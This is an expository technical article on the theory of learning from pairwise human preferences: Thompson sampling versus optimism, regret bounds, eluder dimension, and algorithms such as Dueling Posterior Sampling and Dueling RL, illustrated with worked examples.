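# Thompson sampling for learning from human preferences, from small decision problems to general function classes

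## The problem of learning from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program usually receives a numerical reward after each step. In preference-based reinforcement learning, it instead makes two attempts at a task, and its only feedback is a person's choice between them. Roboticists and developers of language models use this kind of feedback largely because it is easier to collect. Few people could sensibly score each word of a generated answer, but most can say which of two answers they prefer.

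Human judgement is still expensive. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons, used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, very little compared with the internet-scale text used to train its base model. So it matters which attempts the program makes and which pairs it shows. The program may never find anything better if it only repeats what already looks good, but it produces many bad attempts if it tries everything. Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, addresses this by drawing one model at random, with probability proportional to how plausible the model is given the data, and acting as if it were true. The main alternative is optimism, which acts on the most favourable model that the data still allow.

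### Two trajectories and one bit

Wu and Sun's environment is an episodic Markov decision process. Each episode starts in a fixed state and lasts H steps. At every step the learner sees the current state and picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each state-action pair has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never observes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces in one episode. A trajectory τ has total reward r(τ), a number between 0 and H, and a policy π has value V(π), the average total reward of the trajectories it produces.

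There are T rounds. In round t the learner picks a new policy πₜ and a comparator policy π′ₜ and runs each for one episode, which gives two trajectories, τ and τ′. It then decides whether to ask a person to compare them. If it asks, it receives a single bit, and the probability that the person prefers τ is

Φ(r(τ) − r(τ′)).

The link function Φ is increasing, so the person is more likely to prefer the trajectory with the higher total. It also satisfies Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, so when two trajectories have the same total, the person is equally likely to prefer either one. The standard choice is the logistic function, Φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If totals lie between 0 and 1, another option is the linear link Φ(z) = (z + 1)/2.

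This is a fairly strict model of a person. It assumes that one hidden reward function is behind all the answers, that errors depend only on the difference in totals, and that the learner is given Φ in advance.

### The link function and κ

The logistic curve is steep near zero and almost flat far from it, and on the flat part a comparison carries very little information about the size of the difference. Suppose the true difference between two trajectories is either 9 or 10. The person picks the worse one about once in 8,100 comparisons if the difference is 9, and about once in 22,000 if it is 10, so telling these cases apart takes thousands of comparisons. Telling a difference of 0 from a difference of 1 is much easier, because the person picks each trajectory 50% of the time if the difference is 0, and the better one 73% of the time if it is 1.

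Theorists summarise this with a constant, κ, equal to one over the smallest slope of Φ on the range of possible reward differences, here from −H to H. For the logistic link the slope at z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), which is smallest at the two ends of the range, so

κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H).

| Difference in total reward | Probability of preferring the better trajectory | One over the slope at that difference |
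|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 |

For the logistic link, κ is about 5.1 if differences never exceed 1 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The linear link has κ = 2 throughout. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) makes the same assumption about slopes but gives κ = 2 for the logistic link. This looks like a mistake, because the logistic slope never exceeds 1/4 and so κ cannot fall below 4.

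Wu and Sun's bounds grow polynomially with κ, and with the logistic link κ grows exponentially with the range of total rewards. Their guarantees are therefore very weak for long episodes with unscaled rewards. κ can also be large when each episode is a single response. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) treats this case with linear rewards, and there κ can be as large as 2 + exp(2BL) + exp(−2BL), where B and L bound the sizes of the features and the reward parameters.

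But κ describes the least informative pair the learner could show, and a good learner need not keep showing that pair. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for a simpler problem, in which the learner compares single actions rather than trajectories. With utilities between −5 and 5, κ exceeds 22,028, but the same quantity for two nearly equal actions is about 4. Their algorithm discards actions that are unlikely to be best, so that it gradually compares only close competitors. Their regret bound does not contain κ, whereas an earlier bound for the same problem contained κ². So at least some of the dependence on κ in the literature seems to come from the algorithms and proofs rather than from the problem itself. It is less clear that this approach carries over to trajectories, because there the learner chooses policies, and the trajectories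 they produce are random.

### Regret and query complexity

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total value lost against an optimal policy π★:

Regret(T) = the sum over t = 1, …, T of [2V(π★) − V(πₜ) − V(π′ₜ)].

Regret counts the losses of both policies. If only the new policy counted, the learner could experiment recklessly with the comparator without adding to its regret. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner never really improves. Most theorists aim for regret of order √T, at which the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

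The second cost is query complexity, the number of rounds in which the learner asks for a preference. The two costs trade off, because a learner that never asks learns nothing about the reward.

Some authors measure regret by lost comparisons instead of lost value. Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Free Preference Optimization*, define the loss in a round as the probability that the best option beats the first one shown, plus the probability that it beats the second one shown, minus 1. Under this definition, a very bad option adds at most 1/2 to the loss, because a winning probability cannot exceed 1. Under the value definition, an option that is worse by 10 adds 10. Kayal and colleagues use half of Truong's quantity. They note that the two kinds of regret agree up to constants, but those constants depend on the link function, so a bound without κ on lost comparisons does not automatically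 give a bound without κ on lost value. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work on language models that adopted regret based on lost comparisons to avoid bounds exponential in the reward range.

Regret guarantees also differ in which problems they cover. A worst-case bound, which some authors call frequentist, holds for every problem in a given class. A bound on Bayesian regret holds on average over problems drawn from a known prior distribution, and here Wu and Sun assume priors over both the rewards and the transitions. The Bayesian guarantee is weaker, and Russo and Van Roy (2013) explain by how much in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. By Markov's inequality, the regret on a problem drawn from the prior exceeds 20 times its average with probability at most 5%, so a Bayesian bound covers most problems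 up to a constant. It guarantees little for a particular problem that is unlikely under the prior. Bayesian and worst-case regret are equal in symmetric cases, such as Russo and Van Roy's example of a linear reward whose unknown parameter is uniform on the surface of a sphere, because every direction is equally hard.

### Thompson sampling with two hypotheses

In a simple example, policy X always produces trajectory x, and policy Y always produces trajectory y. The two hypotheses about the reward are equally likely at the start. Under "x-better", x has a total reward of 1 and y has 0. Under "y-better", these rewards are swapped. The difference in reward is therefore +1 or −1.

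Before any comparison, Thompson sampling draws each hypothesis half of the time, and so it chooses each policy half of the time. Now a person compares x with y and prefers x. Under x-better this answer had probability Φ(1) = 0.73, and under y-better it had probability Φ(−1) = 0.27. Since the prior was even, Bayes' rule gives x-better a posterior probability of 0.73. In the next round the learner chooses policy X with probability 0.73 and policy Y with probability 0.27. If the person prefers x a second time, the posterior becomes

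0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88,

and the learner chooses X 88% of the time and Y 12% of the time. Each preference for x multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and each preference for y divides them by the same factor. After five preferences for x and none for y, the learner chooses X more than 99% of the time. Exploration fades without anyone setting a schedule for it.

After the first answer, a greedy learner would choose X and be wrong with probability 0.27. Thompson sampling draws its hypothesis independently of the truth, so the two disagree with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.39, and the new policy's expected loss is 0.39 instead of 0.27. But Thompson sampling keeps testing y in case the first answer was a mistake.

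Whether the algorithm learns anything from the test depends on the comparator policy. If both policies in a round are X, the person compares x with itself, both answers are equally likely under either hypothesis, and the posterior does not change. Ordinary Thompson sampling with numerical rewards does not have this problem, but with preferences, the choice of comparator is a substantial part of the algorithm.

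Thompson sampling is much older than reinforcement learning. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) traces it to Thompson's 1933 proposal for trials of two treatments, which was to give the next patient the second treatment with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is better. Some authors therefore call the method probability matching. In a Markov decision process, the learner samples a whole model from the posterior. The algorithm in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) does this at the start of each episode, then follows the policy given by a planning oracle, an assumed subroutine that computes the best policy for a given model. With preference feedback, the comparisons update the posterior over rewards, and the observed state changes update the posterior over transitions.

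Russo and Van Roy also bound the average regret when the learner's prior is wrong. If the true prior gives no hypothesis more than c times the weight that the learner's prior gives it, then the true average regret is at most c times the average under the learner's prior. In the example, suppose that x-better is true 90% of the time but the learner assumes 50%. Then c = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the possible increase in regret is modest. If the learner's prior had given x-better a weight of 0.001, c would be 900 and the bound would be of little use.

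### Optimism on the same example

An optimistic learner keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with the data up to some tolerance, and chooses the policy with the highest value under any hypothesis in that set, rather than drawing a hypothesis at random. Suppose that the learner drops a hypothesis once its posterior probability falls below 5%. At the start both hypotheses are in the set, so policies X and Y might each be worth 1, and a fixed rule has to break the tie. After two preferences for x the policies still tie, because y-better has probability 0.12 and stays in the set, whereas Thompson sampling would favour X by about seven to one. After a third preference for x, the probability of y-better falls to 0.047, so the learner drops it and always chooses X from then on. The rationale is that a policy chosen for its best plausible value either turns out to be that good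 or produces evidence that it is not. Searching for that policy is trivial with two policies and two hypotheses, but it can become intractable with rich classes of models.

Russo and Van Roy found a close connection between the two methods, for the simpler case in which the learner observes numerical rewards for single actions. Let f be the true reward function, A the action that Thompson sampling takes, and A★ the best action. Given the data so far, A and A★ have the same probability distribution, which is just what probability matching means. So for any function U that depends only on the data, U(A) and U(A★) have the same average, and the expected loss in a round is

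E[f(A★) − f(A)] = E[U(A) − f(A)] + E[f(A★) − U(A★)].

Now let U be an upper confidence bound, a value that the true reward rarely exceeds. The second term is then close to zero or negative. The first term is the amount by which U overestimates the reward of the action taken, which shrinks as data accumulate. An optimistic algorithm has a similar decomposition, but only for the U it was built around. For Thompson sampling the identity holds for every U, so its Bayesian regret can be bounded using the best confidence bound anyone can devise, even one too awkward to compute in practice.

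Their simulations fit this account. They used 100 actions with rewards linear in 10 unknown parameters and averaged the results over 5,000 runs of 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling had an average regret of 97.5, compared with 198.7 and 339.7 for two optimistic algorithms that used confidence bounds from theory. An optimistic algorithm whose confidence width they had tuned for this problem did best, with 68.9. So Thompson sampling's advantage over the first two came from their loose theoretical bounds, not from optimism itself. However, the tuned algorithm needs to know the number of rounds in advance, and such tuning isn't possible for a problem faced only once.

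### What comparisons leave open

A learner that observes rewards can estimate the reward of each step separately, but one that observes comparisons gets evidence only about differences between the total rewards of trajectories. Many different sets of per-step rewards produce the same differences. In the simplest case, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step raises the total of every H-step trajectory by 0.1H and leaves the differences unchanged, so no number of comparisons could detect the change.

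That ambiguity is harmless because it does not affect which policy is best, but another kind can matter. Suppose that in every trajectory so far, a robot opens a door and then walks through it. Rewards of 1 for opening the door and 0 for walking through it fit the data exactly as well as 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5. However, these three reward assignments give different totals for a new policy that opens the door and then turns away. Working out which steps contributed to a good total is the credit assignment problem, and preference feedback makes it harder.

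For this reason Wu and Sun's analysis uses a class of reward differences, which are functions that take two trajectories and return the difference between their total rewards. These differences can be estimated accurately from the data, so Wu and Sun do not try to show that the learned reward is accurate at each state and action.

For single actions, comparisons do not seem to be far less efficient than scores. Kayal and colleagues prove that, for common choices of kernel (a function encoding how similar the rewards of two actions should be), finding a nearly optimal action takes the same order of comparisons as of numerical observations. The result ignores constant factors and does not cover credit assignment, which does not arise when there is only one step. Still, it suggests that most of the difficulty does not come from reducing a score to one bit.

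### Measuring a class of functions

When there are few states and actions, the learner can keep a table with one entry for each. Text, images and robot sensor readings have far too many possible values for a table. Under general function approximation, the learner instead starts from a class of candidate functions for rewards, transitions or values. These functions need not be tabular or linear, but the theory usually assumes that the class contains the true one. In the linear class, the simplest useful example, each input has a known list of d numbers, its features, and the function is a weighted sum of these with d unknown weights. Guarantees for general classes depend on how large the class is and on how much the function's values at some inputs reveal about its values at others.

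The bracketing number measures the size of a function class. A bracket consists of a lower function, an upper function and everything between them. The bracketing number at precision ω is the smallest number of brackets of width at most ω that together contain the whole class. For example, in the linear class with one feature, f(u) = wu, with w and u between 0 and 1, cutting the range of w into 100 equal pieces gives 100 brackets of width 0.01. With d features, the numbers of pieces for each weight multiply, so the count is roughly (1/ω)^d. Its logarithm, which appears in regret bounds, is d up to logarithmic factors. For a finite class, the bracketing number is at most the number of functions in the class.

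The eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy, measures how long a learner can keep meeting inputs on which it may still be badly wrong. An input is ε-dependent on earlier inputs if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε on the new one. Otherwise it is ε-independent. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of those before it. The definition is modeled on linear algebra, where the dimension of a vector space is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which each is linearly independent of those before it, but it replaces exact linear combination with approximate prediction.

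For the linear class, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε). The one-feature case shows where the logarithm comes from. Two candidate functions with weights w and w′ differ by |w − w′|u at input u. A new input is independent only if its square exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier inputs, so the squares roughly double at each step, from just above ε² to 1. With ε = 0.01, the longest such sequence has 15 inputs. Wu and Sun's main regret bound for general classes uses the ℓ₁ version of the dimension, which adds absolute differences instead of squared ones. The inputs themselves must then roughly double, and the longest sequence has 8. For any class, the ℓ₁ version is never larger than the squared version, so bounds that use it are at least as good.

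The size of a function class and its eluder dimension can be very different. Russo and Van Roy consider n actions, of which exactly one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. There are only n candidate functions, so the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most log n, about 7 for n = 1,000. But each failed attempt rules out only one candidate, and the eluder dimension is of order n. No algorithm can do much better than trying the actions one after another, so the eluder dimension reflects the difficulty of this problem better than the size of the class does.

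Applying a link function to a linear class can increase the eluder dimension. Russo and Van Roy's bound for generalised linear classes grows with r²d, where r is the ratio of the largest to the smallest slope of the link. For the logistic function on the range from −10 to 10, r is about 5,500 and r² about 30 million. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the definition ranges over the whole class. For logistic models, they show that the eluder dimension of the associated prediction losses can increase exponentially as the allowed parameters and the number of features grow. The constant in the exponent is only 1/4300, so the theorem concerns extreme cases more than typical ones. They also show that the dimension returns to order d, up to logarithms, if the definition counts only functions close to the true one.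 Their setting is bandits and reinforcement learning with numerical costs. Wu and Sun avoid the problem by measuring the eluder dimension of the reward differences before the link function is applied, and κ then appears as a separate factor in their bounds.

The generality of "general function approximation" depends on which classes have a small eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that such classes go beyond generalised linear models, since some with eluder dimension d would need a number of features exponential in d to be written as generalised linear models. It also shows that a link function with a flat section can severely weaken the guarantee. With the ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, the eluder dimension can be exponential in the number of features. ReLU is a standard component of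 neural networks, so a regret bound stated in terms of eluder dimension may hold for a neural reward model but be too large to be informative.

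## Dueling Posterior Sampling: two policies drawn from one posterior

The choice of comparator is easier to study when each episode is a single action. This is the dueling bandit problem, in which the learner picks two of K options, or arms, and sees which one wins. Researchers developed Thompson sampling for dueling bandits before extending it to trajectories.

### From arms to policies

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep a separate posterior for each pair of arms. If arm i has beaten arm j seven times and lost three times, a uniform prior gives a Beta(8, 4) posterior for the probability that i wins. To choose the first arm, the algorithm draws one probability for each pair and takes the arm that beats the most others in that draw. It then draws a new probability for each opponent and takes the one with the highest drawn probability of beating the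 first arm. The first arm counts as its own opponent, with a probability fixed at 1/2, so the algorithm compares it with itself if no other arm draws more than 1/2. This comparison provides no information, but it adds no regret if the arm is the best.

An algorithm that relies only on posterior draws can get stuck on the wrong arm. In Wu and Liu's example, arm 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.501, while arm 2 always beats every arm except arm 1. In a typical draw, arm 2 beats nearly everyone and arm 1 beats only about half of the others, so the algorithm keeps choosing arm 2. To prevent this, Wu and Liu use upper confidence bounds to discard arms that are unlikely to be the winner, which makes the algorithm partly optimistic. They also rule out opponents that almost certainly beat the first arm, because comparing the two again would add little information.

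Wu and Liu proved that the regret of double Thompson sampling is at most of order K² log T if no two arms are exactly evenly matched. They improved this bound to K log T + K² log log T for the case where one arm beats every other. They measure regret by how many other arms the chosen arms beat, so these bounds do not translate directly into lost reward. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, notes that the regret grows with the number of joint winners, because the algorithm breaks ties at random and keeps exploring them all. Wu and Liu's enhanced version breaks ties by estimated regret instead. Other researchers have adapted double Thompson sampling to language models.

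*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) presents Self-Sparring, an algorithm that keeps only one posterior per arm, based on the arm's wins and losses against all opponents. The algorithm draws a value for every arm and picks the arm with the highest value, then repeats this with independent draws from the same posteriors to pick the second arm. It compares the two arms and records a win for one and a loss for the other. With 100 arms, Self-Sparring needs 100 posteriors, whereas Double Thompson Sampling needs 4,950.

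However, an arm's record depends on which opponents it faced. Sui and colleagues handle this problem by first showing that the algorithm converges to the best arm. The mix of opponents therefore stabilizes, and choosing an arm against a fixed mix is an ordinary bandit problem. They obtain an asymptotic regret of order K log T / Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best two arms.

The proof assumes "approximate linearity", which means that if arm i beats arm j by some margin, then i also does better than j against any weaker arm, by at least a fixed fraction γ of that margin. Any smooth increasing link function satisfies this on a bounded range, but γ can be tiny. With the logistic link and arms worth 10, 9 and 0, γ is at most about 1/3,000. Since γ does not appear in the stated rate, the constant presumably absorbs it, and the flat part of the logistic curve may cause the same trouble here as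 it does through κ.

Neither method scales if it treats each policy as a separate arm. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are up to A^(SH) deterministic policies. For six states, two actions and ten steps, that is 2^60, or about 10^18. But these policies share states and actions, so we can learn a lot about one policy from evidence about another.

### One round of the algorithm

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two independent draws of Self-Sparring with posterior sampling for Markov decision processes. They describe the result as the first algorithm for preference-based reinforcement learning with a regret guarantee. Each round has five steps:

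1. Draw a set of transition probabilities and a set of rewards from the posterior, and compute the best policy for them.
2. Draw again, independently, from the same posterior and compute a second policy.
3. Run each policy for one episode.
4. Ask the person which of the two trajectories they prefer.
5. Update the posterior with the observed state changes and the person's answer.

The planning oracle here is value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. In each state it chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward under the sampled model.

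The posterior over transitions is simple because the learner sees every state change. For each state-action pair, Novoseller and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The learner updates it by counting how often each next state occurs. Suppose an action can lead to three states, the prior gives each a count of 1, and the learner has seen them 7, 2 and 0 times. The posterior is then Dirichlet(8, 3, 1), with average probabilities of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. Draws vary around these averages, and vary less as the counts grow.

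The posterior over rewards is harder, because the learner only ever sees one bit about a whole pair of trajectories. Novoseller and colleagues describe each trajectory by a list of d = SA numbers, which count how often it visits each state-action pair. Let x be the counts for the second trajectory minus those for the first, and let r be the list of unknown rewards, so that the difference in total reward is r·x. The label y is +1/2 if the person prefers the second trajectory and −1/2 otherwise. With a linear link of slope 1, the person prefers the second trajectory with probability 1/2 + r·x, so the average label is exactly r·x. This turns the problem into a linear regression of y on x, with estimate

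r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yx, where M = λI + Σ xxᵀ.

Both sums run over past rounds, and λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the rewards towards zero. The algorithm draws rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹. The factor β widens the distribution and grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Credit assignment over two steps

Suppose the robot from the earlier example starts at a closed door and has two steps. It can open the door or wait, and once the door is open, it can walk through or turn away. The person prefers a trajectory in which the robot opens the door and walks through to one in which it waits twice.

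In the order open, wait, walk through, turn away, the difference in visit counts is (1, −2, 1, 0). With λ = 1, the estimated rewards are 0.07 for opening, −0.14 for waiting, 0.07 for walking through and 0 for turning away. The equal estimates for opening and walking through come from the prior. If we leave out β, the comparison reduces the variance of the difference between the two trajectories' totals from 6 to 0.86, but the variance of the difference between the rewards for opening and walking through is still 2. These two rewards are now negatively correlated, so a draw with a high reward for opening tends to have a low one for walking through.

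In the second comparison, the robot opens the door in both trajectories, then walks through in one and turns away in the other. The person prefers the trajectory in which it walks through. The shared first step cancels, so the difference is (0, 0, 1, −1). After both comparisons, the estimates are 0.05 for opening, −0.10 for waiting, 0.20 for walking through and −0.15 for turning away. Most of the credit has moved to walking through because the second comparison varied only the second step.

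So the learner needs pairs of trajectories that differ in the right places. Independent draws produce such pairs as long as the posterior is uncertain. In the earlier example with policies X and Y, the two draws give different policies 39% of the time after one preference for x, and 21% after two. Rounds where they give the same policy are uninformative. Wu and Sun later compared each new policy with the one from the previous round instead.

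### Why both policies converge

Novoseller and colleagues first prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen δ, both policies converge to the optimal one. They show that the learner visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, so its transition model converges to the truth. If the learner stopped visiting a reachable pair, its uncertainty about that pair's reward would stop shrinking. Every later round would then have some fixed positive chance of drawing a reward for that pair high enough for value iteration to produce a policy that seeks it out, so the learner would eventually visit the pair again.

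The argument for rewards depends on having two draws. If the learner stays uncertain about some combination of rewards, such as the reward for opening the door minus the reward for walking through it, there is a fixed positive chance that one draw gives the combination a large positive value and the other a large negative value. One policy then tries to maximize the combination and the other tries to minimize it. Their visit counts therefore differ in a way that makes the comparison informative about the combination. This evidence grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas β² grows only logarithmically, so the uncertainty tends to zero.

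The proof leaves out combinations of rewards that have the same value under every policy, such as a constant added to every step, since these do not affect the choice of policy.

### The information ratio

Convergence alone does not limit the regret incurred along the way. Proofs for linear bandits usually bound the loss in each round by the learner's uncertainty about the action it took. Taking an action also reduces that uncertainty, so the learner cannot keep incurring large losses. Novoseller and colleagues found that this argument does not carry over to preferences, because both trajectories incur regret but the learner gets evidence only about their difference. In an extreme case, both policies visit the same bad states in the same order, so the regret counts twice, but x is zero and M does not change.

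They instead adapt a method that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2016, which relates the loss in a round to the information gained in it. At first they assume that the first policy comes from a fixed distribution, and they consider only the regret of the second. Let y★ be the label that the person would have given if the second policy had been optimal. The information ratio is

Γ = (E[y★ − y])² / (information gained about the optimal policy).

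With the linear link, the average label is the difference in total reward. The first trajectory's total cancels in y★ − y, so the numerator is the square of the second policy's expected loss. The square has to be outside the average. Truong's slides place it inside, which would make the numerator large even for an optimal policy, because the person's answers are random. The denominator is the mutual information between the optimal policy and everything the learner observes in the round. A low ratio means the learner has large losses only in rounds from which it learns a lot.

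By the definition of Γ, the expected loss in a round is the square root of Γ times the information gained. The total information gained cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the optimal policy, measured by its entropy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second policy's regret over N rounds is therefore at most

√(Γ̄ × N × entropy of the optimal policy),

where Γ̄ is an upper bound on Γ. The entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of deterministic policies, SH log A. Novoseller and colleagues show that Γ is at most SA/2 if the learner knows the transition probabilities, and that this bound holds in the limit if it has to learn them.

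The final step lets the first policy's distribution change over time, as it does in the real algorithm. Because both policies converge, this distribution settles down and the bound on Γ still holds in the limit. Adding the regret of both policies gives an asymptotic Bayesian regret of

S√(2AT log A).

Here T counts the time steps of each policy, so N rounds give T = NH. (Their definition of regret counts the steps of both policies together, and under that definition the same argument gives the slightly better rate S√(AT log A).)

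RiverSwim is a standard test problem with six states and two actions, for which the rate is about 10√T. If episodes last ten steps, Γ is at most 6 and the entropy is at most 42, so the regret bound is about 16√N for each policy and 32√N in total. However, a linear link of slope 1 requires that total rewards never differ by more than 1/2, so the two policies together cannot lose more than 1 per round. The bound of 32√N therefore improves on the trivial limit of N only after about 1,000 comparisons. It is also asymptotic, because the proof does not establish how many rounds the learner needs before its transition model is accurate enough.

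The algorithm also seems not to match this part of the proof. The bound on Γ relies on probability matching, which requires the learner to draw from the exact posterior. But the algorithm draws from a normal distribution widened by β, which is not the exact posterior when labels take only two values. I expect this mismatch to matter less in practice than for the theorem.

### Simulations

Novoseller and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated problems, with 100 runs of each method. A program generated the preferences from the true total rewards, which were hidden from the learner.

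| Problem | States | Actions | Temperatures of the logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 2 | 10, 2, 1, 0.001 |
| Random decision processes | 10 | 5 | 10, 2, 1, 0.001 |
| Mountain Car | 100 (a 10 × 10 grid) | 3 | 100, 20, 10, 0.001 |

In RiverSwim, the learner quickly finds a small reward by always choosing one action, but the best policy always chooses the other and reaches a much larger reward. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. It loses one point per step for up to 500 steps.

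The logistic function takes the difference in total reward divided by the temperature. A trajectory whose total reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time at temperature 1 and only 52% of the time at temperature 10. At temperature 0.001, the answers are nearly noiseless. The experiments also included a linear link, scaled so that only the largest possible difference makes the answer certain, and this gave noisier answers than any of the logistic settings.

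The experiments used three models for credit assignment: the linear regression from the theory, Gaussian process regression, and a Gaussian process preference model. Both Gaussian process models can use evidence about one state-action pair to estimate similar ones. The baseline was Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), an earlier method that explores by taking random actions with some probability. The upper reference was PSRL, which is ordinary posterior sampling with the true reward observed at every step.

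Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly outperformed EPMC and was competitive with PSRL, even though it received one bit per pair of trajectories instead of a numerical reward at every step. The choice of credit-assignment model made little difference overall, though the Gaussian process models, which the regret proof does not cover, often did best. In RiverSwim, most models did better with noisier preferences (temperature 1) than with nearly noiseless ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that very consistent preferences make it harder for the learner to escape the small reward.

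These results are encouraging, but EPMC is a fairly weak baseline. Its random exploration is poorly suited to RiverSwim, and its developers did not design it to maximise reward while learning. Novoseller and colleagues did not include an optimistic algorithm or vary the comparator, so the simulations cannot separate the benefit of drawing two policies from the benefit of having a good model.

### Limits of the method

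Dueling Posterior Sampling needs a finite number of states and actions. The regression estimates one reward for each state-action pair, 300 in the Mountain Car problem. Problems with images or text would have far too many pairs, and value iteration would also become impractical. The regret theorem covers only the linear link and linear regression. Novoseller and colleagues conjecture that the proof extends to other credit-assignment models that converge to the truth. The logistic link would need a different argument, because the average label would no longer equal the difference in total reward.

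The algorithm also asks for a preference in every round, even after both policies have converged and the answers have become almost useless. Novoseller and colleagues had in mind problems where running a trial takes about as much effort as asking about it, as can happen with robots or adaptive experiments, so there is little reason to save queries separately. If trials are easy to run and human attention is scarce, the algorithm would need an additional rule for deciding when a comparison is worth asking for.

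## Optimistic algorithms for trajectory preferences

Dueling Posterior Sampling has only an asymptotic guarantee, and only for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Between 2021 and 2023, theorists proved stronger guarantees for optimistic algorithms. Their regret bounds need no prior and hold after any number of rounds for every problem in a class, including classes whose problems have far too many states to list in a table. The algorithms' main weakness is that most would take far too long to run.

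### Linear scores for whole trajectories

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) describes each trajectory τ by a known list of d features, φ(τ). It assumes that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights w, and that the logistic link turns the difference between two trajectories' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. In Dueling Posterior Sampling, the features are counts of visits to state-action pairs, so every step earns its own reward. In *Dueling RL*, a feature can depend on the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot closed every door it opened. The best action may then depend on what the robot did earlier in the episode, so the learner has to consider policies with memory.

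If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute the average features φ(π) of any policy π. Each round then has four steps:

1. Estimate w from past comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every policy that no other policy clearly beats. A policy stays if, against each rival, its estimated lead in score plus an allowance for uncertainty is at least zero.
3. Among the remaining policies, choose the pair whose difference in score is most uncertain.
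4. Run both policies and ask the person to compare their trajectories.

Suppose there are three policies, A, B and C. The estimates put A ahead of B by 0.4, with an allowance of 0.6, and ahead of C by 1.4, with an allowance of 0.4. They put B ahead of C by 1.0, with an allowance of 0.8. The algorithm drops C, which trails A by 1.0 even after the allowance is counted in C's favor. It keeps B, which could still be better than A by up to 0.2. It then compares A with B, the only pair left, although B and C were the most uncertain pair.

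This choice of pair solves the problem Novoseller and colleagues faced, where both policies incur losses but the learner gets evidence only about their difference. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm always keeps the best policy in the set, provided that the allowances are wide enough. If another policy also stays, its estimated deficit against the best one is at most the allowance for that pair, so its true deficit is at most twice the allowance. The algorithm could have compared those two policies, so the pair it chose must be at least as uncertain. The loss in a round is therefore at most a small multiple of the uncertainty about the pair that the person compares, and comparisons reduce that uncertainty.

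With known transitions, the regret is at most of order κd√T, up to logarithms and factors for the sizes of the features and weights. This bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, and its d√T growth matches the known lower bound for linear bandits. The abstract gives the bound as SHd√T, where S seems to be an older symbol for the size of the weights, not the number of states.

With unknown transitions, the algorithm adds an allowance for each state-action pair, which shrinks as the learner tries that pair more often. For S states and A actions, the theorem gives a regret of order

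κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT).

The abstract gives a smaller bound than the theorem, and the published version of *Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2023) repeats it. This bound omits κ and has S√(dT) in place of the theorem's last term, which makes that term about 45 times smaller for a problem like RiverSwim with ten-step episodes. The theorem seems safer to rely on.

### General classes of preferences

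*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to general function classes with Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), an algorithm that does not need a hidden reward. The learner starts from a class of functions f(τ, τ′), each giving a probability that the person prefers τ to τ′. The class must contain the true function, and every function must satisfy f(τ, τ′) + f(τ′, τ) = 1.

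The learner codes each past answer as 1 or 0 and finds the function f̂ with the smallest squared error. Its version space contains every function whose squared differences from f̂, summed over the past pairs, are at most

β = 8 log(2KN/δ).

Here K is the number of rounds and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The covering number N is the number of functions needed to come within 1/K of every member of the class, and it plays the same role as the bracketing number. The uncertainty about a new pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement between any two functions in the version space about that pair.

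These version spaces are very wide. With 1,000 candidate functions, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, β is about 177. A function that differs from f̂ by 0.1 on every pair would stay in the version space for about 17,700 comparisons. With only two candidates, a few hundred comparisons would usually be enough to tell a preference probability of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

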